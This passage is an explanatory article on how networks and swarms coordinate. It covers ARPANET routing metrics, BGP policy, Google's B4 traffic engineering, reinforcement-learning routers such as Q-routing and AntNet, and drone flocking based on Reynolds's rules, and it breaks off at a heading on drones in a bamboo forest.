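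The ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the Internet, began in 1969 with a scheme of this kind. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) reports that neighbours exchanged tables every two-thirds of a second, so eleven rounds would have taken about seven seconds. The metric for a link was the length of its queue at that instant plus a constant. Queues changed so quickly that the tables had little chance to settle, and persistent loops formed.

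### Link-state routing

In May 1979 the ARPANET switched to link-state routing, in which each router measures only its own links. It floods the results through the network by sending them to its neighbours, which pass them on until every router has them. Each router then builds its own copy of the network map and computes its routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, which starts from the router itself and repeatedly adds the nearest router it hasn't yet reached.

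If the link C–D fails in the four-router ring, C floods a single message, and A and B recompute their routes on a map without that link. Their distance estimates don't keep rising, because the message reports what C detected on its own link and doesn't depend on another router's estimate.

This is close to a swarm whose units share all their information, except that the information takes time to arrive. The delay matters because an ARPANET packet carried only its destination, and each router chose the next step itself. Just after the failure, C may already be sending B the packets bound for D, but B hasn't yet received the message and sends them back. *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN* (Krentsel, Saran and colleagues, 2024) notes that even relatively simple protocols of this type can produce loops and dead ends until all the routers agree.

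Routing this way also takes memory, computing and messages. Every router has to store the whole map, and every significant change is sent to every other router. ARPANET routers also sent an update at least every 50 seconds when nothing had changed, in case an earlier one had been lost. Flooding spreads faulty updates as efficiently as correct ones, and in October 1980 faulty updates made the ARPANET unusable for several hours (Rosen (1981), *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*).

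### When routes follow measured delay

The ARPANET's routers chose routes based on the delay on each link, averaged over ten seconds. This worked well in light traffic, because delay then depends mainly on the length and speed of the line. In heavy traffic, most of the delay comes from queues, which depend on the routes, so the measured delay was a poor guide to the delay after every router had reacted to it.

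Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two identical links. If most of the traffic is on the first link, its queue grows and its router reports a high delay to all the other routers, which then move their traffic to the second link at almost the same moment. Ten seconds later the second link has the long queue and the first is nearly empty, so the traffic moves back. This can continue until demand falls, with about half the capacity between the regions idle at any time.

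Each router chose correctly by its own measure, picking the path with the lowest reported delay, but they all responded to the same information at once, which caused problems. The reported delays could also swing widely. On a network of 56 kb/s lines, a busy line's reported delay could be 20 times that of a quiet one, and nothing limited how much it could change between two updates.

In July 1987 the engineers changed the cost and left the rest of the protocol alone. Each router now converted the measured delay $T$ into an estimate of utilisation, the fraction of the link's capacity in use. The conversion used a standard queueing formula,

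$$u = 1 - \frac{s}{T},$$

where $s$ is the time needed to transmit an average packet. With packets of 600 bits on a 56 kb/s line, $s$ is about 10.7 milliseconds, so a delay of 43 milliseconds means that the link is about 75% full.

The router averaged this estimate with the previous ones. On an ordinary 56 kb/s line, the cost stayed flat until the link was half full, then rose to at most three times its idle value. In a network of identical lines, traffic would therefore cross at most two extra links to avoid a busy one. The cost could change by only a little more than half its idle value per update, so traffic with an almost equally good alternative route moved away first and the rest stayed. A link that had just come into service started at its highest cost, so that traffic moved onto it gradually.

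Khanna and Zinky modelled an average ARPANET link, using the network's layout and peak traffic from July 1987. When the link was 75% full, the old metric rose to four times its idle value, and more than 90% of the link's traffic moved to other routes. The revised metric doubled, and less than 30% of the traffic moved. The drawback was that packets no longer always took the path with the lowest delay, even when traffic was light.

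Measurements at peak hours before and after the change suggest that it helped a great deal:

| | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kb/s) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (ms) | 635 | 339 |
| Routing updates per line per second | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Hops actually taken | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Fewest hops possible | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by nearly half although traffic rose by 13%. But the minimum number of hops also fell by 18%, so traffic in August was travelling shorter distances, which would have cut delay under either metric. If delay were proportional to that distance, it would have fallen to about 519 milliseconds, and the further drop to 339 is still large. Congestion also caused far fewer lost packets after the change. The reported 19% reduction in routing updates looks like a slip, since the reduction calculated from the table is 15%, while the interval between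 a node's updates grew by 19%.

The revised metric could still oscillate, but within limits. It also couldn't split a flow, because at any moment each router sent everything for one destination over one link. If a few very large flows made up most of the traffic, adjusting link costs could move each one only as a whole.

### Routing between owners with different interests

The ARPANET's routers all worked towards the same objective. The Internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, whose owners often compete and don't have to disclose what their links cost them. These networks coordinate through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

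Under BGP, each network tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver packets to and lists the networks the packets would cross. Suppose a university buys its connection from provider P. The university announces its addresses to P, P announces the route "P, university" to provider Q, and Q can pass on "Q, P, university". A network rejects any route that already lists it. With such a list, C in the four-router example could have detected that B's route ran through C.

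BGP doesn't require networks to compare routes by the same measure. Each owner sets its own policy for ranking the routes it receives and deciding which to pass on, usually based on what the network earns or pays. A network earns money from its customers, pays its providers, and may exchange traffic with similar networks for free. It therefore tends to prefer routes through customers, then free exchanges, then routes through providers. The number of networks on the list typically matters only between routes that the owner ranks equally.

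Owners are just as selective about which routes they announce. Suppose the university buys connections from both P and Q, and the link between P and Q fails. The university could carry traffic between the two providers, but it would be paying both of them to do so, so it doesn't announce P's routes to Q or Q's to P. If the providers have no other connection, packets between them stop even though a working path exists. A protocol that ranked paths by one shared metric would probably have used that path.

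Conflicting policies can also keep routes from ever settling. For example, three networks in a circle might each have a direct link to the same destination. Each prefers to go through its clockwise neighbour if that neighbour is using its direct link, and otherwise uses its own direct link. If the first network goes direct, the third goes through the first. The second then can't go through the third, so it goes direct, and the first now prefers to go through the second. No combination of choices satisfies all three. The customer-first habits described above prevent this if every network follows them and none is indirectly its own provider, but BGP doesn't enforce them.

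BGP is routing's clearest example of coordination through both cooperation and competition. It is also a good example of a swarm that is hard to control, because nobody can order all the network owners to change a route, and nobody can stop an owner from announcing addresses that belong to someone else.

### Central traffic engineering

A company that owns a whole network can compute all its routes in one place, an approach called central traffic engineering. This is usually part of software-defined networking (SDN), where the operator's own software runs on servers outside the routers and sets the routers' tables. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google did this on B4, its private network between data centres.

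B4's central server groups traffic by starting site, destination and priority. It fills each group's preferred path until one of its links is full, then moves to the next-best path. In one example, a high-priority group needs 20 Gb/s, and the server sends 10 over the direct link, 8.33 through a second site and 1.67 by a longer route. A low-priority group competing for some of the same links gets 5 of the 10 Gb/s it needs. The method reaches at least 99% of the link use of an exact optimisation and runs 25 times as fast.

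Operators commonly fill long-distance links to only 30–40% of capacity on average and keep the rest free for failures and bursts of traffic. On B4, many links ran at close to 100%, and all links together averaged 70% over long periods. Jain and colleagues describe this as two to three times the usual efficiency.

Central control explains only part of that result. Most of B4's traffic is bulk copies that can slow down when a link fails, and Google controls the computers that send them, whereas an Internet provider can't ask its customers to wait. A narrower test, using a day of real traffic data, found that the central method carried 14% more on average than sending everything by the shortest path. Shortest-path routing is fairly easy to beat, though, because it ignores how full the links are.

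The average also understates the benefit in the cases where central planning helps most. Jain and colleagues describe an urgent data copy that runs for eight hours a week and takes half the capacity of the shortest path. Moving it to another route raises average link use by only 5%, but halves the capacity Google has to install.

B4 was small enough for this to be practical. In late 2012 it had 16 sites, and the server treated each site as a single point on its map. The calculation took 0.3 seconds on average and ran about 540 times a day.

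### Why operators keep local rules

Switches need to respond to a broken link without waiting for the central server. When a single link on the B4 network failed, the switches next to it moved traffic to parallel links, and packets were lost for only about 4 milliseconds. By comparison, an empty test command took one second at the 99th percentile to go from the central server to a site's controller and back. Local repair was slower when one type of switch in the middle of a path failed. Its neighbour had to rewrite many table entries, and packets were lost for 3.3 seconds.

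B4 also kept ordinary routing protocols running underneath the central system. If its engineers switched off traffic engineering, packets followed the shortest paths. According to Krentsel and colleagues, every software-defined long-distance network they know of still runs BGP and the link-state protocol IS-IS as a backup.

A centrally controlled network can keep carrying traffic when its controller fails. In Google's tests, its B4 network lost no packets when a central server failed and a standby took over, because the switches kept following their last instructions. But those instructions go out of date. In one later incident, a fault cut off part of the network that carries the controllers' commands, just as engineers were returning some links to service. The routers carried on without using the restored links, and severe congestion lasted until the engineers found and repaired the fault.

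The backup protocols keep packets moving, but they don't take capacity into account. *Decentralizing Software Defined Networking* (Krentsel, 2026) describes an outage in which a typing error during maintenance and a hidden software bug shut down the controllers for part of a network. The routers fell back to shortest paths, which became severely congested. Central planning lets a network run closer to capacity, but a network at 70% has less room to absorb such a shift in traffic than one at 35%, so losing the controllers does more damage.

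Krentsel and colleagues traced 52% of B4's 41 largest outages over four years at least partly to the control system. This doesn't show that B4 failed more often than a network without central control would have.

One proposal is to move the computation back onto the routers. Each router would share the state of its links and the traffic it needs to send with all the others, then run the central server's algorithm on the resulting map of the network. The first router to handle a packet would write the whole route into it, so later routers couldn't send it in a loop if their maps differed. Congestion could still occur briefly while some routers were using old maps.

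The computation took 35% longer on B4's topology because routers have slower processors than servers. But the routers received news and updated their tables so much faster that the whole response was 120 to 150 times as fast, according to Krentsel's later figures. Krentsel and colleagues also measured each recovery in "bad seconds", which weight time by the share of traffic flows missing their service targets. At the 98th percentile, bad seconds for top-priority traffic fell from 146.9 to 2.23. These results come from laboratory routers and a simulator using Google's records, not from a live network, and they compare the design with Google's central system. Still, they suggest that good routes depend more on a full map than on a single controller.

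Google has since described a design that keeps software-defined control but divides it up. Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues (2026) report in *GGN* that Google has merged B4 with B2, its other long-distance network, and split the combined network into separate physical shards and regions. Koley and Singh (2026), two Google engineers, explain in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that each shard has its own control system, which limits how much of the network one failure can affect. They say that traffic grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025 but give no outage figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how much more reliable the new design is.

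## What happens when routers learn their own routes?

The ARPANET's engineers designed their delay metric by hand and had to change it eight years later because heavy traffic made the routes oscillate. A learning router instead works out from its own deliveries which neighbour gets packets to their destination fastest. *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (Boyan and Littman, 1993) describes a simulated network with a small reinforcement learning program in every router. The method, Q-routing, is named after Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how well each possible action will turn out.

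### Q-routing

In Q-routing, router $x$ keeps an estimate $Q_x(d,y)$ for every destination $d$ and neighbour $y$. This is the time a packet needs to reach $d$ if $x$ sends it through $y$, including the wait in $x$'s own queue. The router sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. That neighbour immediately replies with its own best estimate of the time remaining,

$$t = \min_z Q_y(d,z),$$

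where $z$ runs over the neighbours of $y$. If the packet waited for a time $q$ in $x$'s queue and took a time $s$ to cross the link, $x$ now has a fresh figure of $q+s+t$ for the whole journey. It moves its old estimate part of the way towards that figure:

$$Q_x(d,y) \leftarrow Q_x(d,y) + \eta\,\big[\,q + s + t - Q_x(d,y)\,\big].$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new figure, and was usually 0.5. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the packet waits for 2 and crosses the link in 1, and the neighbour replies with an estimate of 5. The new figure is 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, so the estimate moves halfway, to 9. A second packet with the same three figures would lower it to 8.5.

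Because the neighbour replies, the router can learn from a packet long before the packet reaches its destination. The reply is also an estimate, and a poor one at first, but it covers a shorter journey. Accurate estimates therefore tend to appear next to the destination and spread outwards.

The rule closely resembles distance-vector routing, which also adds a link's metric to a neighbour's estimate. Q-routing measures time, including time spent in queues, while the simplest distance-vector protocols count links. Q-routing also updates an estimate whenever a packet moves, but only for the neighbour that received it.

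The main test used 36 nodes in an irregular six-by-six grid, with two well-connected halves and only two routes between them. *A Distributed Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Network Routing* (Littman and Boyan, 1993), an earlier report on the same work, describes the simulator. Packets appeared at random nodes with random destinations, and in each unit of time a node passed on the first packet in its queue. Queues had no size limit, but the simulator generally allowed only 1,000 packets in the network at once.

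Boyan and Littman compared Q-routing with fixed shortest paths. At low load, Q-routing performed badly at first, while it learned the layout, then did about as well as the shortest paths, which are optimal when there are no queues. At higher loads the shortest paths failed, because two nodes in the centre each lay on at least 570 of the 1,260 routes and their queues kept growing. Q-routing sent some of the traffic on a longer route across the top of the grid, and kept working until the load was considerably higher. It also sustained more traffic than shortest paths on a 116-node telephone network.

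The experiment shows that routers can direct traffic around congestion using only local information, but not that they would perform better than routers using a well-designed protocol that responds to load, such as the ARPANET's revised one.

### Shortcuts against stability

Q-routing adapted quickly when Boyan and Littman cut links, changed the direction of most of the traffic or raised the load. When they lowered the load again, it adapted slowly and never got back to the shortest paths.

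This happens because a router updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses. Suppose the route through $y$ now takes 6, but the router's estimate is still 10, from a busy period. The route through $z$ takes 8, which the router estimates correctly. The router sends every packet through $z$, so it never receives a new figure from $y$ and never learns that the route through $y$ is now faster.

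The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is exploration, which means occasionally trying an action that seems worse. But in a network, a packet sent the wrong way lengthens the queues that other packets wait in, which changes the delays that every other router is trying to learn. Because the network keeps changing, the routers can never stop exploring.

Boyan and Littman therefore tried a version called "full echo", in which a router requests estimates from all its neighbours before each decision. These exchanges used a separate channel, so they added nothing to the queues. In the example, the router would get $y$'s estimate and switch to the faster route. At low load, full echo matched the shortest paths. At high load it beat them but did worse than basic Q-routing, because most of the traffic between the two halves kept switching between the central route and the upper one.

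So giving every router more information made the whole network slower under load. The extra information led many routers to the same conclusion at the same time, as the delay reports had on the ARPANET. Because its routers had less information, basic Q-routing missed shortcuts, but it also kept to a workable set of routes. Boyan and Littman knew of no algorithm that was best at every load.

### Learning from probe packets

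Routers can also explore by sending packets only to take measurements. Gianni Di Caro and Marco Dorigo did this in AntNet, which they published in 1998 and modelled on ant trails. Each router regularly sends out a small probe, called a forward ant. The probe waits in the same queues as ordinary packets and records which routers it visits and when. At its destination it becomes a backward ant and returns along the same path, updating each router's routing table on the way.

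An AntNet table holds a probability for each link instead of a single best choice. When a backward ant returns over a link whose probability for that destination is $p$, the router changes the entries as follows:

$$p \leftarrow p + r(1-p), \qquad p' \leftarrow p' - r\,p' \ \text{ for every other link.}$$

The reinforcement $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the trip was fast compared with recent trips to the same place. For example, if three links have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a probe returns over the second with $r = 0.2$, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.44 and 0.16. Ordinary packets then spread over the links, and more of them take the better ones. The table acts as the trail, and a link's probability gradually falls if it brings back no fast probes.

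Other researchers also split the work between kinds of packet. Peshkin and Savova, in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing*, describe a scheme by Subramanian, Druschel and Chen with two sorts of ant. Regular ants follow the current tables and eventually all take the same route, while uniform ants choose links at random and so keep detecting changes. In the Cognitive Packet Network of Gelenbe and colleagues, a few "smart" packets look for good routes and the rest follow the routes they find. Its designers tested it in simulation and on a physical network of only six computers.

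### Learning from a shared reward

Routers can also learn without estimating travel times. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025), in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, describe work that they did in 2001 and posted online only in December 2025. Each of their routers chooses links at random, with probabilities

$$\mu_u(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_{yu}}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\theta_{yu'}}},$$

where $\mu_u(y)$ is the probability of using link $u$ for a packet to destination $y$, and the numbers $\theta$ are what the router learns. When packets arrive, every router in the network receives the same reward $r$, which is minus their total travel time. Each router then updates its numbers by

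$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\, r\, z,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size and $z$ is a fading record of the router's recent choices. This is a policy-gradient method, because on average the steps follow the slope of the reward. Since $r$ is negative, every arrival makes the recent choices a little less likely. Choices that lead to long trips lose most, so over many packets the probabilities shift towards links that shorten trips.

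The routers exchange no estimates, maps or plans. In a three-node network, the quickest way from A to C was through B, but B at first sent half of the packets bound for C the wrong way, so A learned to use the slower direct link. As B improved, A switched to the route through B.

In another test, choosing the fastest route for each packet separately slowed traffic overall. The average delay was 92 when packets were routed this way, but 83 when the routers left unused one link that those packets would have taken. The trained routers avoided that link because their shared reward included the delay each packet caused to others.

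A third network had two links between the same pair of nodes. The fast link could carry only one packet at a time, while the slow link had room for every packet. Two packets left at each step, and losing one added a penalty of 21 points. Sending both over the fast link gave a total penalty of 22 points a step, and sending both over the slow link gave 12. The router learned to use the fast link for a quarter of the packets, which brought the average penalty to 10.75. That is the lowest average possible for a router that chooses at random for each packet separately. A router that remembered its last choice could alternate between the links and reduce the penalty to 7.

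Learning was slow, partly because packets wandered in circles. Tao and colleagues addressed this with reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward to guide learning. In a network of six nodes, each packet carried a record of the last two nodes it had visited, and every router lost 100 points whenever a packet returned to one of them. The penalty made learning much faster, even though it applied to all the routers, not just the one at fault. It didn't change which policy was best, because with unlimited capacity the best routes contain no loops. AntNet instead deletes loops from a probe's record.

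The phrase "without explicit messages" therefore needs a qualification, since every router must still learn how long packets took across the whole network. Tao and colleagues at first assumed that this information arrived instantly, but they report that sending it as ordinary network traffic, with the resulting delays, made little difference. Slow learning is the more serious weakness. According to Peshkin and Savova, the method needs tens of millions of trials to converge in a network of just a few nodes.

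Peshkin and Savova used a related method on Boyan and Littman's 36-node grid. At low load, the method did slightly worse than the alternatives because it kept sending some packets down random links, but at high load it beat Q-routing. They then moved one link so that all the traffic between the two halves had to leave through a single node. At high load, their routers beat a planner with information about every queue, because the planner had to send all packets for a destination the same way, while the routers could split them between two links. When the routers started from random policies, a high learning rate often left them stuck on very poor routes and a low one took too long, so Peshkin and Savova started them on shortest paths instead.

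### Why simultaneous learning is unstable

The proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the right values assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. For a router, the environment includes the other routers. Li and colleagues explain that when each router runs a single-agent method, it treats the others as part of its surroundings and doesn't account for their changing policies. Researchers call the resulting problem non-stationarity. The delay through a neighbour can change because the neighbour has learned something, even if no link has failed and no extra traffic has arrived.

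A small example shows how learning can then go wrong. Suppose two routers share two links, and each link takes 2 milliseconds if one router uses it and 6 if both do. Both routers start with the same delay estimates, choose the link with the lower estimate and have a learning rate of 0.5.

| Round | Estimate for left link | Estimate for right link | Both choose | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
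| 1 | 3 | 4 | Left | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | Right | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 | Left | 6 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 5 | Right | 6 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | Left | 6 |

The routers keep switching links together forever. Their estimates rise towards 6 milliseconds and become almost perfectly accurate, because whichever link they pick does take that long. Each link would take only 2 milliseconds if the routers used different ones. If one router had started with its two estimates swapped, they would have chosen different links in the first round and stayed on them.

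AntNet and the policy-gradient routers make random choices, which help to break such ties. Slower learning also gives each router more time to see the effect of the others' changes, but it delays the response to a real failure.

*Totoro+* (2026) describes a system in which many devices at the edge of a network train a machine learning model together, and each node learns where to send its packets next. It includes a proof that this simultaneous learning settles into an approximate Nash equilibrium, a state in which no node can gain much by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can still be a poor result for the group, as it was in Tao and colleagues' test, where the average cost was 92.

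### Neural networks in the routers

A Q-routing table has one row per destination, so a router sends all packets for the same destination the same way until an estimate changes. *Toward Packet Routing with Fully-distributed Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) replaced the table with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one decision to the next. Each router trained its own network separately. The inputs were the packet's destination, where the last five packets had gone, where the next five were heading, and which neighbour had the longest queue.

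In a three-by-three grid, You and colleagues sent 70% of the packets from one corner to the opposite one. Under Q-routing, the router in the starting corner sent all of them to the same neighbour, and the average delivery time during training swung widely without settling. The new routers spread the packets over both neighbours because, unlike Tao and colleagues' router, they could remember their own recent choices and take them into account.

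A router trains on random samples of its stored recent experiences, but its neighbours are learning too, so a neighbour's estimate may be out of date by then. To correct for this, You and colleagues had the router obtain a new estimate before using an old experience. On a larger network of 25 nodes, learning from scratch took a very long time, so they first trained each neural network to reproduce the lengths of the shortest paths.

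Information from neighbours helped even when it was late. The average delivery took 4.11 milliseconds with immediate reports of queue lengths, and 5.35 milliseconds when reports came only every 5 milliseconds, which is five times as long as a single hop took.

Mai and colleagues designed their neural network around the map of the communication network. It uses graph attention, so it learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node's information. This design made it quicker to train. After 2,000 steps of preliminary training, packets took 6.0 time units on average, against 89.6 with an ordinary neural network. After 5,000 steps, the gap had almost closed, at 5.6 against 6.3.

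They also compared central training with two alternatives. In federated learning, each router trains on its own experience and sends only the resulting changes to a controller, which combines them. In what they call cooperated learning, routers exchange changes only with their neighbours, without a controller. A central trainer was evidently not essential in this simulation. At a load of 3.0 packets per time unit, the average delay was 8.5 with cooperated learning, 9.7 with federated learning and 9.8 with central training. At a load of 3.4, federated learning had the lowest average delay, but the results varied too much to rank the methods firmly.

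Sun and colleagues trained routers in advance on many different link failures, to find a starting policy that could adapt to a new failure after a few more steps of learning. In simulation, packet losses after a failure fell in far fewer rounds of training than without this preparation. The routers also estimated the network-wide reward by repeatedly averaging figures with their neighbours, which avoided broadcasting it to every router.

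### Splitting traffic over prepared paths

More recent systems, which use distributed traffic engineering, give the routers a narrower job. A controller works out a few paths in advance between each pair of places, and the router where traffic enters decides what share to send down each path. No combination of these choices can create a loop, because each path is complete before any packet is sent.

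The main argument for letting routers make their own decisions is speed. Bursts of Internet traffic usually happen within a second, which leaves a central planner little time to respond. *RedTE* (2024) presents routers that decide how to split traffic using only local information, and complete the whole cycle in under 100 milliseconds.

A preprint from November 2026 gives a fuller account of this approach. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, aim to keep the busiest link in the network as empty as possible. Each router sees its own recent traffic and the load and capacity of nearby links. Training takes place centrally, with a critic that estimates how good the routers' combined choices are. To work out how much router $i$ contributed, the trainer compares the actual choices with alternatives in which only that router acts differently:

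$$R_i = Q(s, a) - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} Q\big(s, a^{(h,i)}\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $s$ is the state of the network and $a$ is the set of choices the routers made. Each $a^{(h,i)}$ replaces router $i$'s choice with another and leaves the rest unchanged, and $H$ is the number of alternatives. A positive $R_i$ means that router $i$ did better than it would have on average with the alternatives. Tao and colleagues' penalty for loops did not single out the router responsible in this way.

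On an 11-node network, training with the comparison brought the load on the busiest link down to about 1.1 times the lowest possible value, while training without it stopped at about 1.4 times.

Chen and colleagues also compared their routers with FIGRET, a central planner that uses a neural network. *FIGRET* (2024) explains that spreading traffic over several paths protects against bursts but often worsens performance at ordinary times, so the planner mainly spreads traffic that has been unpredictable in the past. The local routers performed nearly as well as the planner on recorded traffic. With two broken links on the 11-node network, the median load on the busiest link was about 1.10 times the optimum for the local routers and 1.14 times for the planner. This is some evidence that local decisions are more robust, but the margin is small, and the test didn't cover the loss of a router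 or of the controller.

It also did not measure the promised gain in speed. The recorded traffic had one reading every 5 or 15 minutes, too few to show a burst lasting less than a second. Computing time hardly differed, with the neural networks needing 2.1 to 3.1 milliseconds per decision and the central planner 2.6 to 3.4. Any advantage would come from not having to collect measurements and send out instructions, and Chen and colleagues leave the timing of that full cycle to future work.

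### From simulation to live networks

The later studies used different networks, opponents and measures, so their gains can't be ranked against one another.

| Work | Network | Compared with | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 9 and 25 nodes | Q-routing, and a method that sends packets towards shorter queues | Shortest average delivery time at every load | Simulation |
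| Mai and colleagues | 36-node grid and a map of AT&T's network | Shortest paths, three other learning methods and an ideal central router | Carried more traffic than all but the ideal router | Simulation |
| *RedTE* | Six city data centres | Existing traffic engineering | Load on the busiest link 37.4% lower, average queue 78.9% shorter | Real routers on a long-distance network |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 and 24 nodes | Central planners, and the same routers trained without individual credit | Within 10% of the optimum in up to 90.1% of tests on 11 nodes | Testbed across several Chinese cities |

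The nodes in Chen et al.'s testbed were ordinary computers that replayed recorded or artificial traffic. The team also simulated a 43-node network, using only artificial traffic. You et al. acknowledge that their simulation left out much of what makes real networks difficult. Its routers had unlimited queues, all packets were the same size, and no link or node ever failed.

Traffic engineering is in everyday commercial use. Google and Microsoft use it on their long-distance networks. *MegaTE* (Miao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tencent introduced the MegaTE system in its cloud network in December 2022 and cut the delay for real-time applications by up to 51%. But the routers in these systems do not learn independently, and no public network is known to use routers that do.

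The routers closest to practical use don't learn while they route traffic. RedTE trains its routers centrally, as Chen and colleagues note, and the routers in Chen and colleagues' own system follow fixed policies until a controller sends new ones, perhaps once a week. This avoids most of the instability, because neighbouring routers don't change their policies from one packet to the next. It also keeps the operator in charge, since engineers can test new policies before installing them and go back to the old ones if the new ones fail. But the network depends on a controller for training, and the routers can't learn about a new kind of traffic until the next update.

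All of this work also assumes that the routers share an objective. Q-routing needs honest estimates from neighbours, and the policy-gradient routers need delivery times for packets across the whole network. Competing network owners on the Internet are not obliged to provide either, so these results apply to networks with a single owner and offer little evidence about whether learned routing could replace BGP.

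## How do drones fly and divide work as a group?

Unlike routers, drones move and drift in the wind. A sender can usually resend a lost packet, but a drone that acts on an old message can crash. A group of drones has to use local information to fly without colliding or scattering and to decide which drone does which part of the job.

### Reynolds's three rules

In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published a way to animate a flock without drawing each bird's path. Each simulated bird followed three rules: keep apart from close neighbours, match their heading and speed, and stay with the group. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes these rules as repulsion at short range, alignment at middle range and attraction at long range, and says that hundreds of later models build on them.

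On a drone, each rule produces a velocity, and the drone's computer adds the three to its normal cruising velocity. For drone $i$ this gives

$$\mathbf v_i^{\text{desired}} = \mathbf v_i^{\text{cruise}} + \mathbf v_i^{\text{apart}} + \mathbf v_i^{\text{match}} + \mathbf v_i^{\text{together}}.$$

The cruise term has a fixed size and points the way the drone is already flying. A simple version of the other three is

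$$\mathbf v_i^{\text{apart}} = -a\sum_{r_{ij}<10}(10-r_{ij})\,\mathbf n_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf v_i^{\text{match}} = b\sum_{j}(\mathbf v_j-\mathbf v_i), \qquad \mathbf v_i^{\text{together}} = c\sum_{r_{ij}>20}(r_{ij}-20)\,\mathbf n_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the distance to neighbour $j$ in metres, $\mathbf n_{ij}$ is the direction towards it, and $\mathbf v_j$ is its velocity. The gains $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of each rule.

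Suppose drone A is flying east at 4 metres per second. Drone B is 6 metres to the north and is moving east at 4 and north at 2. Drone C is 30 metres to the east and is moving east at 2 and north at 4. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0.1$, A's next step is:

| Term | Calculation | East (m/s) | North (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 4 in the current direction | 4 | 0 |
| Keep apart | 0.5 × (10 − 6), away from B | 0 | −2 |
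| Match heading | 0.25 × the velocity differences from B and C | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Stay together | 0.1 × (30 − 20), towards C | 1 | 0 |
| Desired velocity | Sum | 4.5 | −0.5 |

A should therefore fly at about 4.5 metres per second, turned 6 degrees to the south. B is too close and pushes A south, but both neighbours are heading north, so matching them cancels most of the push. If A recalculates 20 times a second, it flies about 23 centimetres between calculations.

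### What real flight adds

Flocks that are stable in an idealised simulation often oscillate on real drones, partly because of delay. Suppose two drones are slightly too close and each knows only where the other was a second ago. Both keep moving apart for a second after they reach the right distance, then turn back and overshoot again. Matching velocities damps this motion, much as friction would.

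Inertia adds to the problem because the drone's velocity changes only gradually after the autopilot tilts it and changes its rotor speeds. If the difference between actual and required velocity shrinks exponentially with a time constant of one second, drone A makes about 5% of the required change before its next calculation.

Vásárhelyi and colleagues dealt with limited braking by changing the alignment rule. Distant drones may fly at quite different velocities, since they have room to adjust, but close ones may not. The largest permitted difference follows a braking curve,

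$$D(r) = \begin{cases} pr & \text{if } 0 < pr < a/p,\\ \sqrt{2ar - a^2/p^2} & \text{at larger distances,}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the distance left before a chosen stopping point near the neighbour, $a$ is now the preferred braking rate, and $p$ sets how gently the drone finishes braking. With $a = 2$ and $p = 1$, two drones may differ by 6 metres per second when $r$ is 10 metres, but by only 1 when it is 1 metre. The rule acts only on a difference above the limit. A small fixed allowance also lets close neighbours differ slightly, which helps the flock turn.

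Position errors, wind and lost messages can still bring drones too close together. If satellite navigation places each of two drones 3 metres from its true position, they may be up to 6 metres closer than either calculates. A gust can push a drone off course between two corrections. A drone may also turn to avoid an obstacle before its neighbours have received its new direction.

### Thirty drones over open ground

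Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters at a single altitude, at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, inside a square 200 to 260 metres wide whose walls existed only in software. At the nearest point of each wall, the program placed an imaginary drone flying inwards, and any real drone nearby adjusted its velocity to match. The program also placed imaginary drones at obstacles, flying outwards. Because the walls kept the flock in one place, the controller left out Reynolds's third rule.

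Each drone measured its own position and velocity with a satellite navigation receiver. It broadcast them with a time stamp in a 46-byte message, ten times a second over Wi-Fi and once a second over a slower radio with a longer range. Nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80% of the messages. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 metres, but long gaps began to occur beyond 50 metres. During a gap, a drone assumed that its neighbour was still flying straight at its last reported velocity.

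A small computer on each drone combined this information with the rules and gave the autopilot a new desired velocity 20 times a second, without steering commands from a ground station.

The published flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes and had no collisions. Drones averaged 12 to 30 metres from their nearest neighbour, and the distance between the closest pair at any moment stayed between about 5 and 15 metres. In an empty square, the flock either shuttled along the diagonals or circled, although no rule specified either pattern. With obstacles, it split and rejoined less regularly. Vásárhelyi and colleagues selected these flights to represent the most common patterns, so the results show that stable flocking is possible but don't give a failure rate.

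Decisions were fully distributed among the drones, but every drone relied on satellites for its own position and for the positions its neighbours reported. A broken computer would directly affect one drone, whereas jamming the satellite signal over the field could leave all 30 without a position at once, and adding more drones of the same kind wouldn't protect against this.

Larger flocks also bunch up at the walls, because when the front drones slow down to turn, those behind keep pushing forward, as people do in a crowd. Simulations with up to 1,000 drones used obstacles inside the arena to break up this pressure. Vásárhelyi and colleagues warn that very large flocks could otherwise squeeze the front drones dangerously close together.

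### Ten drones in a bamboo forest

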